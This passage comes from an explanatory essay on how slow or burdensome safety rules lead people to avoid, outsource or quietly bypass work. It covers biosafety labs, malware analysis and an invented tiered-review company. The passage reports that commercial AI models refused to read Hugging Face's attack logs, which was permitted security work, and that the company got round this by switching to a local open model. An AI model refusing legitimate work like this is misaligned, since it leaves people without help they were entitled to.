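A rule that makes people wait too long can push them into work it doesn't cover. Researchers told Berger and colleagues that delays might lead scientists to switch to unregulated topics, and that some trained people might take their skills abroad. Los Alamos may be an example, having spent about $1 million over two years sending BSL-3 work to other laboratories, then submitted no proposals for such work in the next two. Its officials blamed the difficulty of outsourcing, but could not give the auditors documents to support this.

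Rules can also lead people to destroy material. Two microbiologists, Casadevall and Relman, suggested that many curators destroyed their microbe collections rather than register them when the American rules took effect. Morse is cautious about this claim, because some collections may have disappeared for lack of money, and the government tried to find new homes for the others. Similarly, a malware analyst might delete a strange file to avoid the paperwork.

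Rules also tend to accumulate. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*, a paper on BSL-4 research, describes how government agencies added stricter programmes of their own to the national regulations. In computer security, Wroclawski and colleagues argue that heavy containment of risky experiments "unnecessarily stifles research", but they offer this as a reason for a new design and don't measure the effect.

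This is evidence that people avoid burdensome work, mostly by legal means. It doesn't show how many secretly break the rules, which is hard to count. The examples from AI are more direct. When commercial models refused to read Hugging Face's attack logs, the company switched to an open model on its own machines, a sensible and lawful way around a safeguard. At Anthropic, reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use for longer. Anthropic doesn't blame this on the workload, but a reviewer with a long queue has an obvious reason to dismiss warnings.

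The analysts in the invented company would face the same temptation. With thousands of artifacts waiting for Tier 3, someone could label an unknown file "known" to move it to Tier 2, or open it on a laptop to save a customer a week's wait. Punishing people for this would probably make them hide it. A fast route for urgent cases would remove much of the reason for these shortcuts, especially if analysts could use it without asking several managers.

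The operator can also use the grading records to check whether people are choosing tiers to save time. The share of artifacts assigned to Tier 3 should depend only on what arrives. If that share falls whenever the queue grows, time pressure is probably affecting the choice of tier, and the laboratory needs more reviewers or a narrower rule.
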